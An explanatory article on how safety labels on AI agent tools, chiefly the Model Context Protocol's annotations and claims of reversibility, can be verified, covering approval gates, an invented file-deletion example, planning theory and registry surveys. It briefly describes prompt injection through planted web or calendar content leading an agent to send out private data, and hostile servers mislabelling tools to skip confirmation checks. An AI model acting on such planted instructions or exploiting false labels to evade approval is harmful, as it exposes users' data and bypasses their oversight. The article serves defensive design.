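# How Declared Safety Properties of AI Agent Actions, Such as Reversibility, Are Verified

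## What agent actions are declared to do, and who relies on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A tool might look up the weather, search a mailbox, edit a file or charge a credit card. To use one, the model produces a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and supplies its arguments. Other software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Many tool calls only fetch information, but others have side effects, which are changes they make beyond returning a result. Some side effects are hard or impossible to undo.

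Someone therefore has to decide which calls may run without a person reviewing them first. Asking about every call wears users out, so developers sort calls in advance. The easiest information to get for this comes from each tool's author, who can attach a label stating that the tool only reads data, that it destroys nothing, or that it can safely run twice. Client programs and company policies then use these labels to determine when to interrupt the user. But a label takes almost no effort to write, and it may be wrong. Verifying a declared safety property means finding evidence for it other than the author's word, and stating the conditions under which that evidence holds.

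### How tools reach an agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which servers offer tools to agents. A server is a program that holds one or more tools, and it may run on the user's own computer or on a stranger's. The agent's application talks to the server through a component called the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, describes this exchange. The client first requests a list of tools, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and expected arguments. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments. In the specification's example, the tool is `get_weather`, the argument is New York, and the reply reports 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The list can change, so a tool that a client saw last week may differ today.

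MCP is a good place to study labels because it is widely used. In July 2026, its lead maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. MCP also involves three separate parties who may never have dealt with one another. The server's author writes the label, the client's developer decides what the client does with it, and the user (or the user's employer) is affected by what the tool does. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

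### The four annotations

The labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are called tool annotations. They were added in the revision of 26 March 2025, and all of them are optional. MCP's schema reference defines a display title and four yes-or-no fields. In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, project contributors Ola Hungerford, Sam Morrow and Luca Chang matched each field with something a client could do in response.

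| Annotation | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify it | False | If true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | It makes only additive updates | True | If true, warn before running |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | Repeating it may have one | False | If true, retry after a failure |
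| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with external entities, as a web search does | Its domain is closed, as with a memory tool | True | If true, examine the output for untrusted content |

The second and third fields have meaning only for a tool that is not read-only. A false value for `destructiveHint` is easy to misread. It means that the tool only adds things, which is a stronger claim than the everyday word suggests, but it does not mean that anyone can undo the addition. None of the four fields covers undoing. For example, sending an e-mail adds a message and removes nothing, so a tool's author could fairly label it non-destructive, even though the sender cannot get the message back once someone has read it.

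`idempotentHint` matters when a call succeeds but the reply is lost. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice, never receives the acknowledgment, and pays again. A client that finds `idempotentHint` set to true will assume the second call is harmless. `openWorldHint` depends more than the other hints on where the server runs, since "external" can mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond one laptop.

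A tool without annotations gets the worst-case default for every field, so the client should presume that it modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A missing label is no evidence of safety, and wrongly presuming that a tool is safe may lose the user's data, whereas wrongly presuming that it is dangerous only makes the user answer one needless question. Not every client follows these defaults strictly, according to the Model Context Protocol post.

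A label that repeats the default gives the client no new information. A client that follows the defaults changes its behavior only when an action is labeled read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat or closed-world. Each of these labels presents the action as safer than the default assumes, so the client becomes less careful. A false label does harm by removing a check that the client would otherwise have made.

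### An invented example: the clean-up tool

The following example, including its figures, is invented. A tool called `tidy_folder` takes a folder and an age in days, and its description reads "moves old files to the bin". The bin keeps files for 30 days. The tool's author has set `readOnlyHint` to false and `destructiveHint` to false, reasoning that a user can restore anything from the bin. But files over 1 GB would soon fill the bin, so one branch of the code deletes them immediately.

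The label is wrong by the schema's definition even for small files, because taking a file out of its folder is not an additive update. An author who reads "destructive" in its ordinary sense could still choose the label in good faith, and few users would object before day 30 if the file is small.

An approval gate is the software step that lets a tool call run, blocks it or asks a person. Suppose the gate in this user's client runs tools labelled non-destructive on any server the user has installed, and asks about the rest. The user tells the agent to free up space on a project drive. The agent finds `tidy_folder` in the list and requests a call with the drive's main folder and an age of 90 days. The gate checks `destructiveHint`, which is false, and lets the call run. The tool moves 409 of the 412 old files to the bin and permanently deletes the other three, which are video recordings of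 several gigabytes each. It returns the message "412 files cleaned up", which the agent passes on to the user. Two weeks later a colleague needs one of the recordings and cannot find it in the bin.

Nothing in this sequence raises an error. The gate applied its rule, the model made a sensible choice from the descriptions it had, and the call succeeded. If the author had omitted the annotations, the default would have applied and the gate would have asked for confirmation, so in this case the annotations did more harm than having no annotations would have. Asking might not have saved the recordings, though. A prompt with the call's arguments would have shown a folder and the number 90, and neither includes the 1 GB rule.

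Hungerford, Morrow and Chang use a similar request in the Model Context Protocol post as an example of annotations working well. A user asks for old files to be removed, the agent chooses a tool named `delete_file`, and the client lists the files before the tool runs. `tidy_folder` lacks the two things this requires, which are a label (or a default) that makes the client stop and a dialog that shows what the tool is about to do to each file.

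### Why the specification settled on "hints"

The people who drafted the annotations recognized at the time that clients might not be able to trust them. According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the change that introduced the annotations. The Model Context Protocol post includes part of the review. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, and especially the ones that describe how a tool operates.

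As a compromise, every annotation became a "hint". Clients must treat hints as untrusted by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on the information it has about the server. The rule now has two wordings. The Model Context Protocol tools page requires clients to consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The Model Context Protocol schema reference, which is closer to Hosmer's position, states that clients should never make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers.

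This partly answers Spahr-Summers's question. Reassuring labels from an unknown server don't justify skipping a check, and a client that ignores them falls back on the cautious defaults. If the server is known, the labels can save the user some interruptions. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind its own login has good reason to read them, while someone who has just installed a server found on the internet has much less. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang report that most clients don't make this distinction and treat installing a server as the sign of trust.

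The rule guards mainly against deceit. Whoever runs a hostile server can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files, but a client that follows the rule will not be deceived. The rule offers little protection against honest mistakes. The developer of `tidy_folder` meant no harm, but the tool's label was false for three files. The user had chosen to install the server, and a client could count it as trusted under either wording.

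### Hint against contract

The Model Context Protocol post distinguishes hints from contracts as a way to judge proposals for new annotations: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." A hint should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, its proponents are asking for a contract, which belongs in the code that grants permissions, carries the messages or runs the tool. Someone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access.

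By that test, the most common use of annotations is awkward. The same post identifies that use as confirmation prompts, and says `readOnlyHint` lets a client skip the dialog. Skipping it is safe only if the label is true, and a client that relies on the label alone is treating a hint as a contract that nobody enforces. The post suggests that a hint can be one input among several, for example in a policy engine (software that applies an organisation's rules to each call) that also checks other signals. This is reasonable where the other signals exist, but the gate in the clean-up example had only the label and the fact of installation.

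Trofimov and Novikov reach a related conclusion from database theory. Established methods for keeping multi-step work consistent depend on knowing whether an operation took effect, and whether someone can hold it back or compensate for it afterwards. They derived the capabilities that a tool interface would need for this and compared them with MCP's annotations. They found that the annotations cannot fully express any of these capabilities, because they give only coarse hints about single calls. In the invoice case, the payment service has to recognise the second request as the same payment, perhaps by an identifier included in both requests. A server can use `idempotentHint` to declare that repetition is harmless, but the client cannot use it to find out whether the first payment went through.

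### The current specification and the proposals to extend it

The newest revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, made large changes to the protocol, including the removal of sessions. The list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) includes none to the four annotations, so the vocabulary of March 2025 is still in force. The maintainers announced in November on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that they plan the next release for 30 March 2027.

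The March 2026 post counted five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features, and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group in April 2026 to consider the subject, counted six. Much of this work is driven by concern that tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. The developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or calendar entry can then get the agent to send out the private data. The four annotations capture this risk poorly because they describe tools one at a time. One draft, SEP-1913, would let servers mark results as sensitive or private and carry those marks through a session.

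Another draft, *SEP-1862*, addresses a weakness that the clean-up tool shares. An annotation applies to the whole tool, so it has to cover the worst thing the tool can do. Sam Morrow of GitHub, posting as SamMorrowDrums (2025), gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that both reads and deletes. Its author must label it destructive, so users get warnings even about harmless reads. Under his proposal, the client would first send the intended arguments, and the server would return annotations for that particular call. An honest and careful server could then report that a `tidy_folder` call was about to affect three large files, provided that it checked the folder before replying. Dumbris describes a suggestion even closer to the clean-up example, from a community discussion in March 2026, for a `reversibleHint` that would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently.

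None of these proposals has passed. The charter listed four as drafts, and the group it created can only make recommendations. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index of proposals listed no new annotation as accepted or final. This does not mean they were rejected, since the protocol's guidelines allow even a proposal that goes dormant for lack of a sponsor to return when it finds one. Acceptance would not solve the main problem, however, because each proposal lets a server declare more but still requires the client to trust what the server declares.

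### Four grades of support

A claim such as "this tool destroys nothing" can be declared, attested, tested or enforced by construction. These four grades of backing rule out different things, as the example of the clean-up tool shows.

The claim is only declared. The author has set a field to false, which places no limit on what the tool can do. The field does record the author's position, so a client could notice if the label later changed or if it contradicted the description.

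A claim is attested when an identified party has signed it or otherwise vouched for it. A valid signature on the label of `tidy_folder` would rule out forgery or a change made between the author and the client, and it would identify someone to hold responsible. It would not have saved the recordings, because the author believed the label and would have signed it. A signature from an outside reviewer is worth more, but how much more depends on what the reviewer actually examined.

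Testing provides evidence from the tool itself. Someone fills a folder, runs the tool, and compares the files before and after. If the folder held a hundred small documents, the tester would find them all in the bin and the tool would pass. Including a 2 GB file could expose the deletion, but a tester who checked only the folder and the tool's return message would still miss it, because the file leaves the folder and the tool reports success whether the file is binned or deleted. So a test rules out the failures that its cases would have triggered, in the places the tester looked, for the version the tester ran. Last month's result may concern code that no longer runs, because servers can change their tools.

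Enforcement by construction restricts what a tool is able to do. An administrator could run `tidy_folder` under an account that can move files into the bin but cannot delete or overwrite them. The branch for large files would then fail with an error, and the recordings would stay where they were, whatever the label stated and whether or not anyone knew about the branch. This prevents all immediate deletions through that account. It would not stop a different process from emptying the bin after 30 days, and it fails if the administrator has set the permissions wrongly, so the permissions also need testing.

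Only the last two grades yield a verified property, meaning one supported by evidence beyond someone's word, and both come with conditions. They are also more available to the server's operator, who can restrict the server's account or inspect its disk. A client that calls a tool on someone else's server can do neither and sees only what comes through the interface. Trofimov and Novikov centre their analysis on this limit. Even if the operator of a remote `tidy_folder` has fully restricted the account, the user has only another declaration unless the operator also provides some evidence of the restriction.

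## What it means for an action to be reversible, and what can be proved about it

To verify that an action is reversible, someone must first define what undoing it means. The developer of `tidy_folder` had the bin in mind, while the colleague who went looking for the recording only cared whether the video still existed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a definition written for agent tools. Under this definition, whether an action is reversible always depends on the principal, the person or program whose authority and means of recovery are in question.

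### Exact restoration and the five classes

Under this definition, a principal can restore the exact earlier state only if three requirements are met. A version history or a copy made before the call must contain the full earlier state. The principal must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

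Any of these can fail while the others hold. An audit log may contain every value a call overwrote, but a user without write access to the database cannot restore them. If an agent publishes a confidential figure and the user deletes the post a minute later, the page looks as it did before, but some readers already know the figure, and restoring a backup cannot change that.

Waghmare and Sufi base five classes on this definition and have drafted a registry that assigns one of them to each of 536 real tools. Several examples below come from Git, a system that keeps the history of a set of files.

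| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes no external state within the declared boundary | Act autonomously | Show the changes staged for the next Git commit |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify | Make a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Create a database table |
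| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask for each action | Clear the changes staged for the next Git commit |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it beyond recovery, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously | Run an SQL query that writes to a database |

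The worst effect of a call determines its class. When `tidy_folder` moves the small files to the bin, that effect is R1 if nobody outside has acted on the change, but the call also destroys the recordings, which makes the whole call R4 unless a backup exists. R3 is the least tidy class, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. It includes both cases where recovery needs a person and whole categories of change, such as changes to access rights, that a user could sometimes reverse in seconds.

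Two conventions limit what a class covers. First, a class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover a tool that malfunctions. Second, if a change sends an incidental notification, such as an e-mail to the followers of an edited document, the class depends on whether someone can recover the document. A reviewer who counts the e-mail as disclosure will choose a higher class. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. He approved most of the ratings in batches from AI proposals, so the figures don't measure accuracy. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who would carry out the recovery, and the name of a class doesn't state these assumptions.

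### Compensation

The idea behind R2 comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas" for transactions that run too long to keep their data locked. A saga divides the work into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

Their airline example shows how compensation differs from restoration. One step reserves a seat, and its compensating step cancels the reservation by subtracting one from the number of reserved seats. Writing back the old number could erase bookings that other customers made in the meantime. The database ends up in an acceptable state that may never have existed before.

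Whether a state is acceptable depends on the principal as well as the software. A test can show that a refund arrived and that the airline kept a €20 fee, but only the customer or an agreed policy can determine whether losing €20 is acceptable. Waghmare and Sufi therefore require explicit conditions for cost and residue, and do not treat the existence of a refund or delete command as proof of compensation. Even a small residue can prevent exact restoration. For example, dropping a newly created table in SQLite may leave an empty internal table behind.

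### What the runtime can undo alone

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) defines reversibility differently, in terms of what an agent's runtime can undo. The runtime is the software that carries out the agent's calls and loads its skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend the agent. A side effect is reversible if it leaves a single object in a state that the runtime can undo using a recent snapshot, without outside coordination. It is irreversible if the runtime alone cannot restore the affected part of the world. By this definition, buffered file writes and database transactions with rollback are reversible, while e-mails, public posts and blockchain transactions are not.

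The two definitions classify some ordinary actions differently. Suppose an agent deletes a private report from a cloud drive. The drive keeps old versions for 30 days, the user can restore them without asking anyone, and nobody else has opened the folder. All three of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements hold, so the deletion is R1. But Metere's list of irreversible actions includes deletion from a remote store that the runtime does not control.

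They can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose an agent writes a wrong price to a file in a local folder whose contents a web server publishes. The runtime buffered the write and has a snapshot, so it would classify the write as reversible. If a customer has already seen the price and placed an order, Waghmare and Sufi's definition rules out exact restoration. Metere treats effects on counterparties outside the runtime's coordination as irreversible, but the runtime could apply that rule only if it had information about the web server.

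The runtime can apply Metere's definition using the route it took for each write, without inspecting the file system. However, this leads to some unnecessary questions about recoverable deletions and misses some effects beyond the restored object. Waghmare and Sufi's definition is closer to what a user means by getting something back, but it depends on facts about permissions, retention and readers that no single program is likely to have. An organisation that combines tools from both schemes would have to translate between them, since "reversible" in one does not imply R1 in the other.

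### Why one label per tool is not enough

Whether an action is reversible can vary while the code stays the same, as when `tidy_folder` handles a large video. Waghmare and Sufi handle this with rules that check a call's arguments and lower the class for narrowly defined safe forms. They warn against rules that check only that a dangerous keyword is absent. A database query that begins with SELECT usually just reads data, but it can call a function that writes.

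However, rules about arguments would not have saved the recordings, because a call with a harmless folder name and age limit could become destructive a day later, once a large video had passed the limit. The risk depended on the state of the drive, which a gate could check only by inspecting the drive or getting a preview from the tool.

Reversibility also depends on who is trying to recover the files. If only an administrator can open the bin on a shared drive, moving a file there is restorable for the administrator and R3 for everyone else. Agents often run under their own accounts, and an account with permission to delete files may not have permission to restore them. If a label omits the principal, the reader can't tell who is supposed to be able to undo the action.

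An action can then become irreversible without the agent doing anything further. A file that the user could take back out of the bin on day 29 is gone on day 31. An approval gate should therefore check whether recovery will still be possible when someone is likely to notice the mistake. A colleague who looks after two weeks could still restore the file, but an annual audit would come too late.

Exact restoration may no longer be desirable once someone else has changed the same object, because it can erase their work. Suppose an agent edits a document, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the user then restores the copy from before the agent's edit. This returns the document to exactly its earlier state but deletes the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this loss in their tests of file recovery, and they conclude that a restoration check must measure whether later legitimate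 changes survive as well as whether the unwanted change is gone.

A tool's author could state the conditions under which its actions are reversible instead of labelling the whole tool by its worst case. For `tidy_folder`, an accurate declaration might be that the folder's owner can restore files of up to 1 GB for 30 days, provided that nobody has reused their names. Someone could check each part of that declaration. The yes-or-no fields of the Model Context Protocol cannot express these conditions, and no combination of those fields yields R2 when Waghmare and Sufi translate trusted annotations into their classes.

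An organisation can make an action restorable by copying the affected data beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme lets the organisation lower the action's class if the software confirms the copy before the call runs. If the copy fails, the original class applies. The copy can restore only the data it contains, so a backup of a file cannot justify a lower class for a payment that the same call makes.

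### What would refute or support each label

Safety labels differ in what one would have to observe to disprove them. Some describe every trace (the record of a single execution) separately, others compare traces, and reversibility concerns what could happen next.

"Read-only" is a claim about each trace, and one observed write refutes it. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a safety property, meaning that any violation occurs at a definite point in a run and nothing later in the run can repair it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that monitors that watch a program and halt it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. "Read-only" is therefore a comparatively easy label for an operator to back up with restricted permissions.

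Testing cannot prove that an action never writes, even when no trace shows a write. A later call may write, or an earlier write may have happened outside the observation boundary, which is the set of systems and records where the tester can see changes.

Idempotence is the property of being safe to repeat. If *a*(*s*) is the state that results from performing action *a* in state *s*, idempotence means that *a*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*s*). A tester has to compare the state after one call with the state after two, either by starting two runs from the same state or by recording both calls in one run with a snapshot between them. In the invoice case from the previous section, a log of the first payment alone would look the same whether or not the service recognises a repeated request. In a 2010 paper, Michael Clarkson and Schneider called requirements on sets of traces "hyperproperties", and idempotence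 is one that a pair of traces can refute.

Reversibility has a different logical form. An action *a* is reversible if, for every relevant state *s*, there exists a sequence of actions *π* such that *π*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. The "there exists" condition makes reversibility hard to test. If a log ends after `tidy_folder` moves a file to the bin, it is equally consistent with a bin that can restore the file and one that cannot, so it doesn't show whether the move is reversible.

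If the log later shows that the user restored the file byte for byte, the successful undo is a witness, an actual example of the recovery that the claim says is possible. It proves that the action was reversible for that user, in that state and on that day. Proving the action irreversible would require showing that every sequence of actions available to the principal fails, so one failed undo is not enough. The restore command may have failed because the original folder no longer existed, and the user could recreate the folder and try again, or find yesterday's backup.

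| Claim | What refutes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool only reads | One observed write | Permissions that block every write |
| The tool destroys nothing | One observed deletion or overwrite | Permissions that allow only additions |
| The call is safe to repeat | A pair of runs in which the repetition changes something more | Paired tests, and a design that recognises repeated requests |
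| A named command undoes the call | One failure under the stated conditions | Successful undos in the states tested, or a proof over a model |
| Some way to undo the call exists | A proof that every available sequence of actions fails | One successful undo, for the state tested |
| No outsider has seen the change | One observed outside reader | Isolation that keeps outsiders away |

A reversibility claim is much easier to test if it names the recovery procedure. A single failure on day 12 would disprove "the restore command undoes this within 30 days", but almost any failed attempt would leave "the user can undo this" standing, because some other method might work. Waghmare and Sufi ask for declarations that specify the recovery action, the affected state, the principal's authority, the saved information and the conditions under which recovery works. One of their own registry entries failed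 such a test because the documented undo for a Git commit did not restore everything when a merge was pending. This refuted the claim that the command always works but left open whether another procedure would.

Exact restoration means that a recovery exists and that no outsider saw the change. A successful undo is evidence only for the first claim. Verifying the second requires access logs or isolation, because restoring a file perfectly doesn't show who read it in the meantime.

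### What Rice's theorem does and does not exclude

There is a general limit on using a program to check the label by reading the tool's code instead of testing the tool. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a given property of what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

No algorithm can correctly decide for every tool whether it is read-only. For example, a tool could run an arbitrary computation and delete a file if the computation finishes. This tool is read-only exactly when the computation runs forever, so a perfect checker for "read-only" could also determine whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

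The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is always right. A checker that meets only two of these demands is still possible. It may answer "unknown" for some programs, or reject every tool whose code contains a call to a delete function, including some tools that would never reach that call. One can also prove a property of a particular program, and many tools are short enough for this to be practical. Developers can also write tools in a restricted language for which the question is decidable. The theorem does not limit enforcement, because permissions can block writes without any prediction of whether a program will attempt one.

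For a tool on someone else's server, the theorem is rarely the obstacle, since the client has no code to analyse.

### Reversibility in classical planning

Researchers in automated planning have studied reversibility mathematically for more than twenty years, using models simple enough to allow proofs. In these models, a state is a list of the facts that are true. An action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal.

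*Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, by Eiter, Erdem and Faber, studies how an agent can recover when a plan goes wrong. In its opening example, a shopper picks up an expensive carton of milk by mistake and discovers at the till that she cannot pay. If she notices earlier, she can put the milk back and resume her plan from that point. The paper defines a reverse action as one that, performed after the original action, always leads back to the state before it. It extends this definition to reverse plans, which may have several steps, and conditional reverse plans, which work only if a stated condition holds. A reverse plan can be much shorter than the sequence it undoes. For example, if an agent has moved a block four times, carrying it once to its original place restores the original state.

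Reversing an action differs from ordinary planning in that the state the agent must return to is generally unknown, as Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007) point out in *On Reversing Actions*. Suppose a tool sets a price to €10 whatever it was before. An agent that finds the price at €10 cannot tell whether to restore €8 or €9. A suitable reverse action exists in either case, but the agent needs a record of the earlier price to choose the right one. Waghmare and Sufi's requirement that a record contain the earlier state meets this need.

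*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines reversibility relative to a condition *φ*. An action is reversible under *φ* if, for every state that satisfies *φ* and allows the action, some plan leads back to that state after the action is taken. The plan may differ from state to state. If the same plan works for all of those states, the action is *uniformly* reversible under *φ*. If *φ* covers every state in which the action is possible, the reversibility is universal.

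*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives the example of a truck that drives from A to B on one-way roads. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, driving to C and then to A undoes the trip regardless of where any packages are, so the action is universally and uniformly reversible. If no route leads from B back to A, nothing can undo the trip in any state.

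They then add a rule that a truck may enter only a free location. The two-step return now works only while C is free, so the trip is uniformly reversible under that condition but no longer in every state.

A second truck, which is not in their example, shows why a failed undo proves so little. Suppose it is standing at C when the first truck drives from A to B. The usual return fails at once, because C is occupied. But an agent that controls both trucks can still recover in five moves:

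1. The second truck drives from C to A.
2. The first truck drives from B to C.
3. The second truck drives from A to B.
4. The first truck drives from C to A.
5. The second truck drives from B to C.

Both trucks are then back where they were. An agent that controls only the first truck has no such plan, because it cannot make the other driver leave. Whether the same trip on the same roads is restorable therefore depends on which trucks the principal controls.

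Chrpa and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, a single plan can undo an action in every state exactly when the plan involves only variables that the action's precondition mentions. If the plan relied on any other variable, that variable would have the wrong value in some state, and the plan would either fail or leave a change behind. For example, the precondition for driving from A to B does not mention location C, so a plan that relies on C being free cannot undo the drive in every state.

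The result can guide tool design. If a tool runs only when the caller supplies the correct current price, the call contains the information needed for recovery. If the tool also accepts the reverse change, calling it again with the old and new prices swapped undoes the original call in the model. A tool that overwrites whatever it finds cannot have a single reverse plan, because different earlier states lead to the same result.

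### How hard the question is to decide

Even in these simplified models, deciding whether an action is reversible can take an enormous amount of computation. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2020 framework paper with the basic result that, for actions with a single predictable outcome, deciding reversibility under a condition is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem's description, and every known method can take exponential time. Deciding whether a plan for a given goal exists is equally hard.

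Med and colleagues extended the analysis to actions with several possible outcomes, such as a tool call that might time out halfway. They distinguish weak reversibility, where recovery is possible, from strong reversibility, where the agent can guarantee recovery whatever the outcome. A user who relies on an undo presumably wants strong reversibility, which takes more computation to check.

In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues study the planning problem closest to checking a label on a tool. Their subject is action schemas, which have parameters as a tool has arguments. For example, "load package *p* into truck *t* at location *l*" is a schema, and unloading the same package from the same truck at the same location undoes it for any *p*, *t* and *l*. Once this is proved for the schema, it does not have to be checked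 for each package.

| Question about an action | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One predictable outcome: can the agent undo it under a given condition? | PSPACE-complete |
| Several possible outcomes: is recovery possible? | PSPACE-complete |
| Several possible outcomes: can the agent guarantee recovery? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Schema with parameters, any logical condition, any number of objects | Undecidable |
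| Schema with parameters, a fixed finite set of objects | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Schema with parameters, one reverse plan for every state and object | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with a polynomial limit on the length of the reverse plan | NP-complete |

EXPTIME and EXPSPACE are the classes of problems that computers can solve with exponential time and exponential memory, respectively. For an NP problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one may be slow. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers every case correctly. The problem here is undecidable because conditions can be any statement in first-order logic, and it becomes decidable under suitable restrictions.

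As the bottom rows show, the strongest claim, that the same short procedure always works, is easier to decide than the weaker claim that some recovery exists in each state. There are fewer plans to search, because only those within the action's own precondition qualify. Someone writing a label therefore helps both testers and anyone attempting a proof by naming a recovery procedure, and a tester can refute the claim with one failure.

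These are also worst-case results, and much of the computation can be done in advance. Eiter and colleagues proposed computing a library of reverse plans offline so that an agent can quickly retrieve a suitable one, in some cases in time proportional to the size of the problem. POLAR, a recent system for tool-calling agents, similarly looks for inverse sequences of actions before it lets a call run.

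A more serious limitation is that a proof covers only the facts in the model. If posting a message makes "the message is online" true and deleting it makes this false, then posting is provably reversible in a model containing only that fact. Suppose the model also includes the fact "a customer has read the message", which reading makes true and no action makes false. Nothing can then restore the earlier state once a customer has read the message. Both proofs are correct, but the first model leaves out the customer, and no amount of computation on that model would reveal the omission. Anyone applying a planning result to a real tool must therefore show separately that the tool does what the model describes and that the model includes the people and systems the action can affect.

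### Reversibility as something an agent learns

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, faced the same problem without a model to reason over. *Leave No Trace* (2017), by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, trains an agent on two policies together, one that performs the task and one that returns the agent to its starting conditions. If the agent estimates that an action would make the return unlikely to succeed, it abandons the attempt and resets. Relative reachability, introduced by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, penalizes an agent according to how much harder it makes states to reach than they would have been from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. Breaking a vase brings a larger penalty than moving it, because no later action leads back to the states with an intact vase.

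Both methods can account for how difficult an action is to undo, which a yes-or-no definition ignores. But the agent estimates recovery from past experience, and its estimate may be wrong for an action whose consequences it has never encountered.

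## Surveys of the labels that tools carry

A careful author could state who can undo an action, how, and for how long, but real servers give clients only whichever of the four Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotations the author filled in. Two surveys from the summer of 2026 counted these annotations. In the survey of remote servers, 26% of tools had no annotations. In the survey of servers that run on the user's own computer, 59% had none.

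Both surveys drew on the official MCP registry, a public list where developers publish their servers. Neither tested whether any tool behaves as its label states, so the figures count what developers declare, including any false labels.

### A census of remote servers

Trofimov and Novikov took a full snapshot of the registry on 27 July 2026. Keeping only the latest version of each server reduced its 59,625 entries to 18,688. They excluded the 9,454 servers that had no remote address, because listing those servers' tools would have required installing and running them. They sent each of the other 9,234 an anonymous request for its list of tools. Just over half (4,838) returned at least one tool. Connections to another 4,318 failed, 74 servers did not reply in time, and four returned an empty list. The replies described 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server.

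For each tool, the census recorded every field as true, false or omitted, which separates an author's claim from a default.

| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four fields set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Labelled read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
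| `destructiveHint` set on a tool also labelled read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| `destructiveHint` set to true where it applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column is necessary because a single publisher, `io.github.pipeworx-io`, runs 1,274 of the responding servers and supplies 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0% of the total. All of its tools have all four fields set. Barely half of the remaining tools have any annotation.

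Each of the four fields can take three values, which gives 81 possible combinations. Of these, 66 occur, but the three most common cover 75.8% of all tools. The most common combination marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world, which gives a client reason to skip the confirmation dialog and retry freely. This combination is the dominant publisher's template. Judging from the figures, about four in five of that publisher's tools carry it, and it is uncommon among other publishers' tools.

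The template may well be right for all of those tools, since it would accurately describe a service that only looks up data. However, the census does not show whether anyone considered the tools one at a time, and Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about authors' intent. Authors in general do make some distinctions, as 76.7% of servers that have several tools and set at least one field use more than one combination. The distinctions are coarse, though, and on the median server that sets any field, one combination covers 79.4% of the tools.

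`destructiveHint` is set on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools also carry a read-only label, which makes the field meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, so a count of filled-in fields can mislead readers about how many authors have classified the risk.

That 12.9% includes the 3.1% of all tools for which the field is true, which only repeats the default. Subtracting these leaves 9.8% of all tools, or roughly 9,600, for which the field is false. A false value changes what a client does, and an author can easily set it wrongly, as the developer of the invented `tidy_folder` tool did. Tools with a false value outnumber those labelled destructive by about three to one, and the dominant publisher has little effect on the ratio.

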